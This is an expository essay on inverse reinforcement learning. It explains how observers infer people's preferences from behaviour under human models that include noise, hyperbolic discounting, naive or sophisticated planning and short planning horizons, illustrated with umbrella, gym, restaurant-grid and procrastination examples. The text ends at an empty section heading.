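# Modelling people as bounded, hierarchical planners when learning their preferences

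## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and why people are hard to model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. An observer assumes something about how people turn wants into actions, then looks for the wants that would best explain a person's actions. Econometricians have long done much the same, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the two fields independently reached very similar formulas. In the largest published application they know of, researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. AI researchers also study IRL because nobody can write down everything a machine ought to take into account. A machine meant to help people therefore has to learn some of it by watching them.

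Inferring preferences from behaviour is weakest in its assumption about how people plan. People look only a short way ahead, think for a limited time and work through one subgoal after another. An observer who ignores this will mistake the effects of people's limits for preferences.

### A small decision, forwards and backwards

Most work on IRL describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process. For example, a woman is about to leave for work under a grey sky. The *states* are being at home, arriving dry and arriving wet. At home she has two *actions*, to take her umbrella or to leave it. The *transitions* are the chances of moving from one state to another. With the umbrella she always arrives dry, and without it she has a 40% chance of arriving wet. Her *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much she values it, say −1 for carrying the umbrella, −5 for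 arriving wet and 0 for arriving dry. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of taking the umbrella when she is at home.

Exponential discounting is the usual way to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. It multiplies the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward keeps 90% of its value if it is one step away, 81% if it is two steps away, and a little under half if it is seven steps away. Each extra step removes the same fraction of the remaining value, so someone who discounts this way never changes her ranking of two future rewards merely because time has passed.

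The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the total reward she can expect from the next state onwards if she acts as well as possible. Taking the umbrella is worth −1 and leaving it is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × (−5) = −1.8, so a perfect planner with these rewards takes the umbrella every time.

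IRL reverses that calculation by inferring rewards from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment. The observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

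Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed early methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. They encountered a problem they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. In the umbrella example, the woman takes her umbrella whenever the penalty for arriving wet is above about 2.8, so her perfect record is consistent with both a mild dislike of rain and a horror of it. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that favours the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals.

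Fitting the behaviour is therefore easy. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. These rewards reproduce every observed frequency, but they are useless once the surroundings change. If the chance of rain falls to 5%, they still predict that the person will take an umbrella as often as before, because they were calculated from choices made in the old weather. The true reward function would predict that the person now tends to leave it at home.

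### The Bayesian form

Ramachandran and Amir gave up the search for a single answer. They describe an agent that keeps returning to a state from which it moves on, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, to that same state or to one of two others. Perhaps it values the first state. Perhaps it values one of the others and returns to the first because that is the way there. The behaviour leaves all three explanations standing, so they let the observer hold a probability for each, using Bayes' theorem:

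$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{reward}) \times P(\text{reward})$$

The last term is the prior, which is what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour. It can carry information, for instance that in most tasks a few goal states matter a lot and the rest hardly at all. The middle term is the *human model*, the assumed rule by which a person's reward function produces their behaviour. This term contains all the method's assumptions about psychology. With a different human model, the same actions support different conclusions about what the person wants.

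Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that their policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets the observer multiply the probabilities of separate choices. Researchers have since relaxed the first assumption more readily than the second. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier methods that allow for uncertain or suboptimal people, and all of them still treat the person's policy as fixed.

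### The Boltzmann choice rule

Nobody is a perfect planner, and under a model of perfect planning a single slip has probability zero. The standard repair is the Boltzmann choice rule, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches the perfect planner. Only differences in value matter. For the woman with the umbrella the difference is 0.8, so at $\beta = 1$ the odds in favour of taking it are $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2 to 1, and she takes it 69% of the time. At $\beta = 3$ she takes it 92% of the time. Errors under this rule are random, and the costlier an error, the rarer it is. (Versions of the rule differ over whether the person reckons with her own future slips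 when she works out the values. With a single decision it makes no difference.)

Now suppose the observer doesn't know how she feels about rain. Either she minds it (−5 for arriving wet) or she hardly minds it (−1), and the observer starts out thinking these equally likely. One grey morning she leaves the umbrella at home. What that morning proves depends on the human model:

| Human model | Chance of leaving it if she minds rain | Chance of leaving it if she hardly minds | Observer's new probability that she hardly minds |
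|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 8% | 87% | 91% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 31% | 65% | 68% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, but she thinks only of the doorstep | 73% | 73% | 50% |

In the bottom row, she considers the nuisance of carrying the umbrella but not the weather. Her planning horizon, the number of steps ahead over which she counts consequences, is too short for her feelings about rain to affect her choice, so the choice gives no evidence about them. An observer using any of the other rows would still draw a conclusion about those feelings.

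### Where the rule comes from

The Boltzmann rule is convenient, which is one reason for its popularity. It also has a theoretical defence, and the defence starts from the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, picture a chooser who begins with some default probabilities $p_0$ over the options and must spend effort to move away from them. They require that the costs of successive moves add up and that reaching a less probable event costs more. Only one form of cost meets those requirements, a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability. The chooser then picks the probabilities $p$ that maximise

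$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected utility of the choice. The second is the amount of information needed to get from the default probabilities to the final ones, weighted by $1/\beta$. The solution is $p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$, which is the Boltzmann rule if the default probabilities are all equal.

The umbrella example shows the trade-off between expected utility and thought. At $\beta = 1$, tossing a coin requires no thought and has an expected utility of −1.40. Always taking the umbrella raises the expected utility to −1 but adds an information penalty of 0.69, for a total of −1.69. The Boltzmann mixture, which takes the umbrella 69% of the time, has an expected utility of −1.25 and a penalty of only 0.07. Its total of −1.32 is the best that any mixture can reach. On this account, her occasional lapses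 are the sensible result of not thinking very hard about the choice.

An old objection to theories of this kind is that finding the best choice while accounting for the effort of thinking is harder than simply finding the best choice, so a person with limited ability to compute would have to compute more. Ortega and Braun answer that the chooser needn't solve this problem at all. She samples options at random and keeps the best so far until her resources run out, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off between effort and the quality of the choice. They illustrate this with draws from an urn of numbered balls, where each further draw adds less to the expected maximum. In one of their examples, with a small charge per draw, the best policy is to stop after 35. They also prove that $\beta$ behaves like the number of samples, in that the Boltzmann probabilities and the probabilities of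 best-of-$n$ sampling converge as the number grows. But both also concentrate on the best option as the number grows, so the theorem gives little assurance that they match for someone who looks at only two or three options.

The defence has a more basic gap. Under the plain rule, the chance of an error depends only on how much worse the worse option is, so it is the same whether the drawback is obvious or appears ten steps later. But some of the most common mistakes people make have serious consequences, and they are common because those consequences are hard to see.

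Another weakness appears if the woman owns two identical umbrellas. The rule treats them as separate options, so at $\beta = 1$ her predicted chance of taking an umbrella rises from 69% to 82%, though neither her wishes nor the weather have changed. Ortega and Braun's version can account for this because the default probabilities may change with the set of options, but the observer then has to know how the person groups her options before she starts to think.

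The formula also leaves open what the randomness represents. Rawat and Rust describe several interpretations. Econometricians usually treat it as hidden taste: each morning the woman has passing reasons that the observer can't see, and she chooses perfectly given those reasons. In Bayesian IRL, the same percentages represent optimisation errors. Under the information-cost interpretation, they reflect thinking that wasn't worth the effort. If the randomness is hidden taste, she didn't want the umbrella on the 31% of mornings she left without it, and a helper who pressed it on her would be a nuisance. If it is error, she left the umbrella by mistake and might be grateful for the help. Counting her choices more carefully won't show which interpretation is correct.

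Treating a person's errors as random can be a reasonable approximation when the person is nearly optimal. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had stopped learning shortly before they reached the best policy, and others planned over a slightly too short horizon. The method recovered their rewards considerably better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. People often deviate much further from optimal behaviour, and more systematically, than these agents did.

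### Bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is the idea that people choose within limits on knowledge and computation. Its classic statement is Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his alternatives, has a complete ranking of outcomes and can calculate which alternative leads to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in any choice of real complexity. He proposed treating the limits of the chooser's own mind as constraints on the problem, just like those set by the outside world, and wrote that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie inside the person.

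Simon used chess to compare exhaustive search with the search a player actually does. From a middle-game position, eight moves by each side allow roughly $10^{24}$ legal continuations. Simon examined fewer than 100 lines by looking for a clearly winning kind of position and then for a move that leads there. A player who works this way stops at the first good move he finds. A house seller does the same if he sets an acceptable price of $15,000 and takes the first offer above it.

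When people accept the first satisfactory option, an observer can't assume it is the one they would most prefer. A seller who accepts $16,000 would still have preferred $25,000, but he took the first satisfactory offer because he didn't know whether a better one was coming. His choice reflects his threshold and the order in which the offers arrived, and only indirectly how much he values money. Simon also described players who plan to a fixed horizon and estimate the value of the position they expect to reach there, since calculating it exactly would require planning further ahead. Their moves depend on these estimates as well as on their aims, and an observer can't see either.

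### Complete futures and unfinished essays

Russell applied these limits to AI. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he argues that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, and should learn about them from human behaviour, including choices, commands, requests and even inaction. He defines the objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible futures with a probability for each, and a complete future is the whole course of events. The discounted sum of rewards is one way to score such a future.

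Defining preferences over whole futures is demanding but sensible. If preferences concerned only the next hour, a machine could satisfy them and ruin the following year. But no one has ever compared two complete futures, and Russell says that human actions do not reflect human preferences, in part because our computational powers are so small relative to the decisions we face. An observer therefore has to infer these preferences from the behaviour of people who can't see that far ahead.

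His first illustration is a game of chess in which the loser made a mistake that led to a forced loss. A machine that saw the move and assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. Under that assumption, a player who wants to win has zero probability of making the mistake, so by Bayes' theorem the machine becomes certain that the player wanted to lose, however unlikely that seemed at the start.

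The Boltzmann rule keeps the observer from misreading a single blunder, but not a repeated one. Suppose the observer begins by thinking that one player in a thousand wants to lose, that a win is worth one unit more than a loss to everyone else, and that $\beta = 2$. With two moves to choose from, someone who wants to win picks the losing one 12% of the time. After one blunder, the probability that this player wants to lose is still under 1%. After five blunders of the same kind it is about 96%, because the rule treats blunders as independent random slips, and a player who wants to win would rarely make all five. But a beginner who can't see a certain trap falls into it every time, so the observer would wrongly conclude that he wants to lose. The observer could avoid this by lowering $\beta$, but then the beginner's good moves would also be weaker evidence of what he wants. The observer needs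 a human model in which a person who badly wants to win still misses that trap. Russell likewise concludes that the machine has to take account of people's actual cognitive mechanisms.

The second example is Russell writing his essay. A chess program in his place might consider every possible sequence of words. Russell instead commits to writing the essay, then chooses among subtasks such as writing the introduction or reading more about how to elicit preferences. The lower levels are word choice, then keystrokes, then commands to the hand muscles. His commitments are provisional, and at any moment he is in the middle of several overlapping hierarchies. In Russell's view, people have to plan this way because their computation is limited, and a machine will probably need to know a good deal about these hierarchies to understand what people do.

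Suppose someone spends two hours of an afternoon reading papers on preference elicitation. An observer who assumes that people choose each minute by its consequences for their complete future would conclude that this person either enjoys the reading for its own sake or has no better use for the time. Both conclusions may be wrong, because the reading may just be the next item under a goal the person adopted last month and hasn't reconsidered. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that applying existing methods to people who plan like this risks inferring "pathologically wrong values". They model such planning with options, which are ready-made courses of several actions that a person can choose as a single step.

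Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, still describe standard IRL as using the simple picture, in which a person sums reward over all future steps and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. They add that some assumption about planning is unavoidable because many pairs of a reward function and a planning process produce the same behaviour, a result they credit to Armstrong and Mindermann among others. The man reading in the library might love papers and plan well, or he might be bored by them and be following a plan he made in March. The question to ask about any human model is therefore which parts of the behaviour it attributes to what the person wants, and which to what the person could not foresee, work out or do.

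## People who give in to temptation or put work off

A smoker who wants to quit may still smoke every day. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out that an observer could predict this smoker's behaviour well without identifying what she values. As with the chess beginner's repeated blunder, an observer using the Boltzmann rule would mistake the daily lapse for a strong preference. To avoid this error in cases of temptation and procrastination, researchers usually change how the human model discounts the future.

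### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward at delay $d$ by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the discounting. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, a reward keeps half its value if it is one day away, a third if it is two days away and 1/31 if it is thirty days away. The first day of waiting takes away half the value. The thirty-first takes away only about 3% of what is left.

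Suppose someone with $k = 1$ can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The $100 is worth 100 to her and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so she takes the $100. If the choice is instead between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the payments are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she prefers to wait the extra day. But if she can choose again on day 30, she faces the first choice and takes the $100. Her preference switches when the $100 is nine days away, at which point the two payments are worth the same to her.

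Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) trace this result to a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz. A planner who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps also discounts non-exponentially, and so can show these reversals.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

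If a person's preferences are going to change, what she does depends on whether she knows it, as well as on her discount curve.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. Each comes one step after the last, and going home at any point is worth 0. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

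A *naive* planner expects her later self to weigh things as she does now. She buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts what her later self will do. She sees that she would never exercise, so she doesn't buy the membership. (Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who sticks to the preferences she had at the start and does exercise. With exponential discounting, all three types behave alike.)

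Evans and colleagues express the difference in a pair of equations that refer to each other. In the notation of the umbrella example, they are:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\,Q_{d+1}(s',a')\,\big]$$

$$P_d(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q_d(s,a)}$$

Here $d$ is how far in the future the planner imagines making a choice, $s'$ is the state she expects to reach next, and $a'$ is the action she expects to take there. In the first equation, an action's value is its discounted reward plus the value she expects to follow. The second equation is the Boltzmann rule.

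The two types differ only in where $a'$ comes from. The naive planner draws it from $P_{d+1}$, as if her later self will still see the choice from today's distance. The sophisticated planner draws it from $P_0$, as if the choice were immediate. Since people always act with $d = 0$, only the sophisticated planner predicts her own choices correctly. Before joining the gym, the naive planner values the exercise and its benefits at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and expects to exercise. The sophisticated planner calculates −16 + 30/2 = −1 and predicts that she won't.

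### The restaurant grid

Evans and colleagues apply these equations to people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, one of them nearer the starting point. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a person can enjoy a doughnut but regret it afterwards.

In one episode, a man taking the shortest route to the café passes the farther doughnut shop and goes in. This makes little sense for a standard planner, because he would have gone to the nearer branch if he preferred doughnuts and kept walking if he preferred the café. In another episode, a walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

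Some invented numbers show how the same tastes can produce both walks. Suppose a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the café gives 2 and then 9. With $k = 1$, the options look like this:

| Option | Value from the start | Value one step from the farther doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop, 4 steps from the start | 1.00 | |
| Farther doughnut shop, 5 steps | 0.81 | 3.00 |
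| Café by the direct route, 7 steps | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| Café by the detour, 9 steps | 1.02 | |

The naive walker sets out for the café because 1.25 is the highest value he can see. At the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 3.00 to him and continuing to the café is worth 2.30, so he goes in. The sophisticated walker knows the direct route will end in a doughnut worth 0.81 from where she stands, so she takes the detour.

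An observer has to infer what produced the walk from the walk itself. Evans and colleagues treat the rewards, the walker's beliefs about which shops are open, the strength of discounting, the amount of random noise and the type of planner as unknown. They start with every value in a fixed range equally likely, then use Bayes' theorem to find which combinations best explain the walk. For the man who ends up in the doughnut shop, they infer that either his choices are very noisy or he is naive. If he is naive, he must value the café more than the doughnut, because he set out for it, but not by enough to make him walk past the shop.

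That range can be narrow. With the other invented numbers held fixed, the café's later reward has to be between about 6.8 and 12.5 to produce the naive walk, and between about 8.8 and 12.5 to produce the detour. Above 12.5, the walker could pass the doughnut shop without giving in, and would have no reason to avoid it.

### Human judges

No one knows the true preferences of an imaginary person on a grid, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgement, assuming that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

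In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two walks. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the shops, and they had already seen two trips that suggested he preferred the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second, above explanations such as wanting variety, preferring doughnuts or enjoying a long walk. The result shows that people find temptation a natural explanation, but the background information had already weakened the main alternatives, that the walker preferred doughnuts or was mistaken about the shops.

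The second experiment removed that help. The judges saw no earlier trips, the walker might be misinformed, and the two doughnut shops might differ in quality. In the detour episode, the noodle shop was closed. This time the judges wrote their own explanations, 31 for the doughnut walk and 40 for the detour. False beliefs and ordinary preferences now ranked above temptation, both in their explanations and in the model. The man might not have known about the nearer branch, or might have thought the farther one made better doughnuts. The other walker might have been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café.

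The model ranks temptation lower because it requires a narrow range of rewards. Even a naive planner would rarely take that walk, because most combinations of tastes would send him straight to one place or the other. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model had the same top three explanations, but this is a loose test because there were only four categories and the fourth was "other".

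In the third experiment, 50 people watched the same walker make three trips on slightly different maps. He ate doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once. Both a count of his choices and a model without time inconsistency suggest that he prefers doughnuts. That model can account for the detour only as noise, which also makes its predictions of his later choices vague. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because the doughnut trips could be lapses, whereas someone who simply liked doughnuts would have no reason to make the detour.

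Of the 50 human judges, 27 (54%) also said he preferred the café. An even split would be 25, which is within the published margin of error of 7 points. The match with the model's 0.59 is also weak evidence, because 0.59 measures one observer's confidence and 54% is the share of people who chose the café. Still, if people took the most frequent choice as the preferred one, a large majority should have said doughnuts. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that people judge by counting, but much weaker evidence that they reason as the model does. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

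### Nine days to finish a task

Steinhardt and Evans apply the same idea to procrastination in an essay on how IRL fails when its model of the human is wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, with a penalty of 1, or wait, with no penalty. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows the penalty for working and wants to infer $R$. Alice waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

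A perfect planner would never do this. If the task were worth doing, she would do it on the first day, because waiting only adds to the charge. Otherwise she would not do it at all. Hyperbolic discounting easily produces this behaviour. Suppose $k = 1$, $R = 2.6$ and the reward arrives the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37. If she is naive, she waits, intending to work tomorrow, and makes the same comparison the next morning. On the ninth day she can no longer put the task off, and she works because 0.30 is still better than nothing.

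A sophisticated Alice with the same rewards would finish on day 3. She knows that if she doesn't work that day, she won't do the task until day 6, and doing it then is worth only 0.27 when judged from day 3. So even someone who foresees her own procrastination may put the work off for a while.

Steinhardt and Evans compare what two observers infer each day. One assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, this observer is very confident that $R$ is too small to make the work worthwhile, meaning that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it on day 9, the observer attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. Its estimate of $R$ jumps back to roughly where it started, so it has learned almost nothing about how much she values the task.

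The other observer allows that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, estimates the strength of her discounting along with $R$, and never becomes confident that she doesn't care. An assistant that relied on the first observer might stop reminding her about the paper on day 6, just when she could use a reminder, while one that relied on the second would have a reason to continue reminding her.

### What unlimited observation leaves open

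The discounting observer does better because it considers the right explanation. Skalse and Abate study an observer that knows exactly how the person discounts, how noisy her choices are and how the environment works, and has unlimited data on her behaviour. They prove that even this observer generally cannot work out what she should do if she were patient.

Skalse and Abate's gym example shows why when the woman in it is compared with another, invented here, who likes belonging to a gym, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it afterwards. Both women are naive hyperbolic discounters with $k = 1$.

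| | Wants to be fit | Likes belonging |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from later benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, compared with going home | +1 | +1 |
| Value of exercising once a member, compared with going home | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

The Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in value, which are the same for both women. At any level of noise, they therefore have the same probability of joining and the same probability of skipping the exercise. Observing their choices can't distinguish them, even though only the first woman would be grateful for a push to exercise.

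The observer can infer from the behaviour only the reward for exercising plus *half* the later benefit, which is −1 for both women. To advise a patient person, the observer needs the reward for exercising plus the *whole* benefit, which is 14 for one and −1 for the other. This problem doesn't arise with exponential discounting as long as the advice uses the person's own discount factor. Many reward functions still fit the behaviour, but the same plan is best under all of them.

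Skalse and Abate prove the general result for environments that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps. The person must also be able to affect the chance of reaching at least one state, which is true of nearly any environment of interest. If the person gives the first step of delay a different weight from the one used in the advice, then for any reward function, some other reward function would produce exactly the same behaviour but call for different advice. If the two weightings differ only at later steps, this still happens in some environment. The result covers naive, sophisticated and resolute planners with Boltzmann noise. It assumes that the observer has the right human model, and Skalse and Abate treat the effects of a wrong one in separate work.

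This seriously limits what can be inferred about preferences from behaviour alone, but it doesn't make the restaurant study pointless. The theorem allows any reward for any action in any state. Evans and colleagues assume that both branches sell the same doughnuts, at least in their basic example, and that a restaurant is worth the same on every visit. Restrictions like these can rule out alternative explanations. At the gym, an observer who is sure that nobody enjoys paying for a membership can rule out the second woman. But the observer can't get that certainty from the behaviour, and would be wrong if she exists.

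### A rival account with two systems

Both the restaurant model and the deadline model treat the undiscounted rewards as what the person really wants. This sides with her patient self, even though a hyperbolic discounter has different preferences at every moment. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) instead divides the person into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, each with its own stable reward function. The slow system makes the final choice, but overriding the fast one takes effort proportional to how much reward the fast one loses.

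In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The fast system values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, and the slow system values them at −1 and 1. Self-control reduces the value of a choice by $\psi$ for each unit the fast system gives up, so kale now is worth $1 - \psi$ and the doughnut is worth −1. The dieter chooses kale if $\psi$ is at most 2. When the snack is for tomorrow, the fast system discounts it more heavily than the slow system does and loses less by giving it up. With his discount factors of 0.6 for the fast system and 0.99 for the slow one, the limit on $\psi$ rises to 3.3. Someone with $\psi$ between 2 and 3.3 eats the doughnut today and commits to kale for tomorrow, much as a hyperbolic discounter would.

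Peysakhovich simulated such dieters on a grid with one doughnut and one kale smoothie. Dieters who started far from the doughnut walked around it to reach the smoothie, but those who started next to it ate it. Even with plenty of data and the true discount rates, standard IRL inferred that the dieters liked doughnuts, because it had no other way to explain why they ate them. IRL with the correct two-system model correctly inferred that only the fast system valued doughnuts.

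The two-system model is useful in practice because it gives one standard for judging whether help has made someone better off, provided that the slow system's rewards are the person's true ones. But assuming this decides in advance whether the dieter really wants to keep to the diet, which is the question that matters most to them. Some people who eat doughnuts and feel they shouldn't would, on reflection, rather drop the diet.

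### Mistaking something else for temptation

An observer who has learned to look for temptation can find it where there is none. They might credit the walker who took the detour with resisting doughnuts when she had only gone to look for noodles. False beliefs are also a common source of confusion. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café for a drink, not knowing that it has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew would infer that she wanted a walk.

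People who doubt that a reward will come can also look impatient. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get a second. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* reports that children waited 734 seconds on average, out of a possible 900. Children who had first seen commitments broken waited 535 seconds if the outcome had been bad and 394 if it had been good. A child who doubts that the second marshmallow will come has less reason to wait, however patient she is. An observer who assumed it was certain would instead attribute the shorter waits to steeper discounting.

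Someone who abandons a plan hasn't necessarily given in to temptation. McGuire and Kable (2012), in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience*, point out that when the length of a delay is uncertain, giving up partway can be the best choice. Suppose a commuter knows that her bus usually comes within ten minutes and otherwise takes an hour. It makes sense for her to wait at first, then walk if the bus hasn't come after ten minutes. Her preferences haven't changed, but she has learned that the bus will take an hour.

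Procrastination is harder still to identify. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study people who must finish a task by a deadline when its difficulty varies from day to day. They use a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of everything after today by one extra factor. A factor of 1 means no special preference for the present, and lower values mean more temptation to put things off. In their model, people become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, whatever their factor. Even someone with a factor of 1 may wait for an easier day, and they have less to gain by waiting as the days run out.

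Heidhues and Strack give the example of a parking fine due within thirty days. One driver has a present-bias factor of 1 and the other 0.8, and their daily costs of paying follow slightly different distributions. On every day, the two drivers' chances of paying, if they haven't yet done so, differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, both are just above 73%. Heidhues and Strack then prove that for any pattern in which the chance of finishing never falls from one day to the next, and for any degree of present bias, some distribution of daily costs and benefits would produce exactly that pattern. This holds whether the person is fully naive or sophisticated.

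An observer can still get a precise estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution, but the estimate depends heavily on that shape. In another example, the person is perfectly consistent, and the observer knows the average of her payoffs and how much they vary. Assuming a normal distribution gives an estimated factor of about 0.82, while a logistic distribution gives 0.76, a Laplace distribution 0.63 and an extreme value distribution 0.56. Any of these estimates would be mistaken for evidence of procrastination. The logistic case matters most for IRL because, in a choice between working and waiting, it is equivalent to the Boltzmann rule with the randomness interpreted as hidden taste.

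This weakens the contrast between the two observers of Alice. Both assume that the work is equally burdensome every day, so neither can consider that she may have been busy until the ninth. The discounting observer is right not to conclude that she doesn't care, but nine days of choices aren't enough to establish whether she was procrastinating.

The hyperbolic curve may partly reflect trouble with arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked 500 people to choose between earlier and later payments, and also to make matching choices with no delay. For example, $50 in twelve months became $50 reduced by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. In these matching choices, any valuation that isn't exponential loses money. People still undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. The usual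 method of estimating the present-bias factor from the shape of the curve gave 0.85, even though no payment was delayed. People who made larger errors in these tasks also tended to look more hyperbolic when the delays were real, with a correlation of 0.34.

These experiments mostly involve money, so they provide little evidence about how strongly a doughnut in a shop window tempts people. But they do suggest caution about setting $k$ from people's choices between payments and then using it to interpret the rest of their behaviour. Enke and colleagues find that the problem doesn't affect tests of whether people's choices change when both payments are delayed by the same amount. For example, people might choose between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and then between the same amounts on days 30 and 31.

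## Pedestrians and drivers who look only a short way ahead

While a hyperbolic discounter gives distant rewards a small but nonzero weight, a person who plans only a few steps ahead gives no weight to anything beyond the last step she considers. This truncation leads an observer to make different mistakes than discounting does.

Suppose a woman can stay where she is, which is worth 0, or take six steps with a reward of −1 each and then collect a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the six steps are worth −4.69 at the start and the final reward is worth 5.31. Setting out is worth 0.63, so she goes. A second woman has the same rewards and discount factor but looks only three steps ahead. She counts −1, −0.9 and −0.81 but not the final reward, so she values setting out at −2.71 and stays.

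| Steps to the reward | Value of setting out, full horizon | Value of setting out, three-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| 3 | 4.58 | −2.71 |
| 6 | 0.63 | −2.71 |
| 7 | −0.43 | −2.71 |

The value of going falls gradually with distance for the first woman, but drops abruptly for the second once the reward is outside her window. A steeper discount can produce the same choices for a reward of one particular size. With a discount factor of 0.5, a planner also goes from two steps away and stays put from three. But if the reward rises to 20, that planner goes from three steps away as well, while the three-step planner would stay put there even for a reward of 1,000. Kim and colleagues prove that no exponential discount reproduces the weights of a truncated sum, because discounting never reduces a weight to zero.

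Suppose an observer who assumes a full horizon watches the second woman. If he assumes she is a perfect planner, he concludes from her staying that the reward is worth less than 8.82 to her. If he uses the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, he sees her set out about 6% of the time and infers a reward of 3.7. Watching her for longer makes him more confident in the wrong value. Her choices from six steps away are no evidence about the reward, as with the woman who thought only of the doorstep.

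The opposite error occurs when the assumed horizon is too short. The first woman, choosing by the same rule, sets out 65% of the time. An observer who thinks she looks only three steps ahead can't explain this by her wanting the reward, because he believes it is too far away for her to consider. If he can also infer how she feels about the steps, he will conclude that each one is worth +0.23 to her, which means she enjoys the walk. He will then expect her to set out just as often when there is no reward at the end.

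### What lies beyond the window

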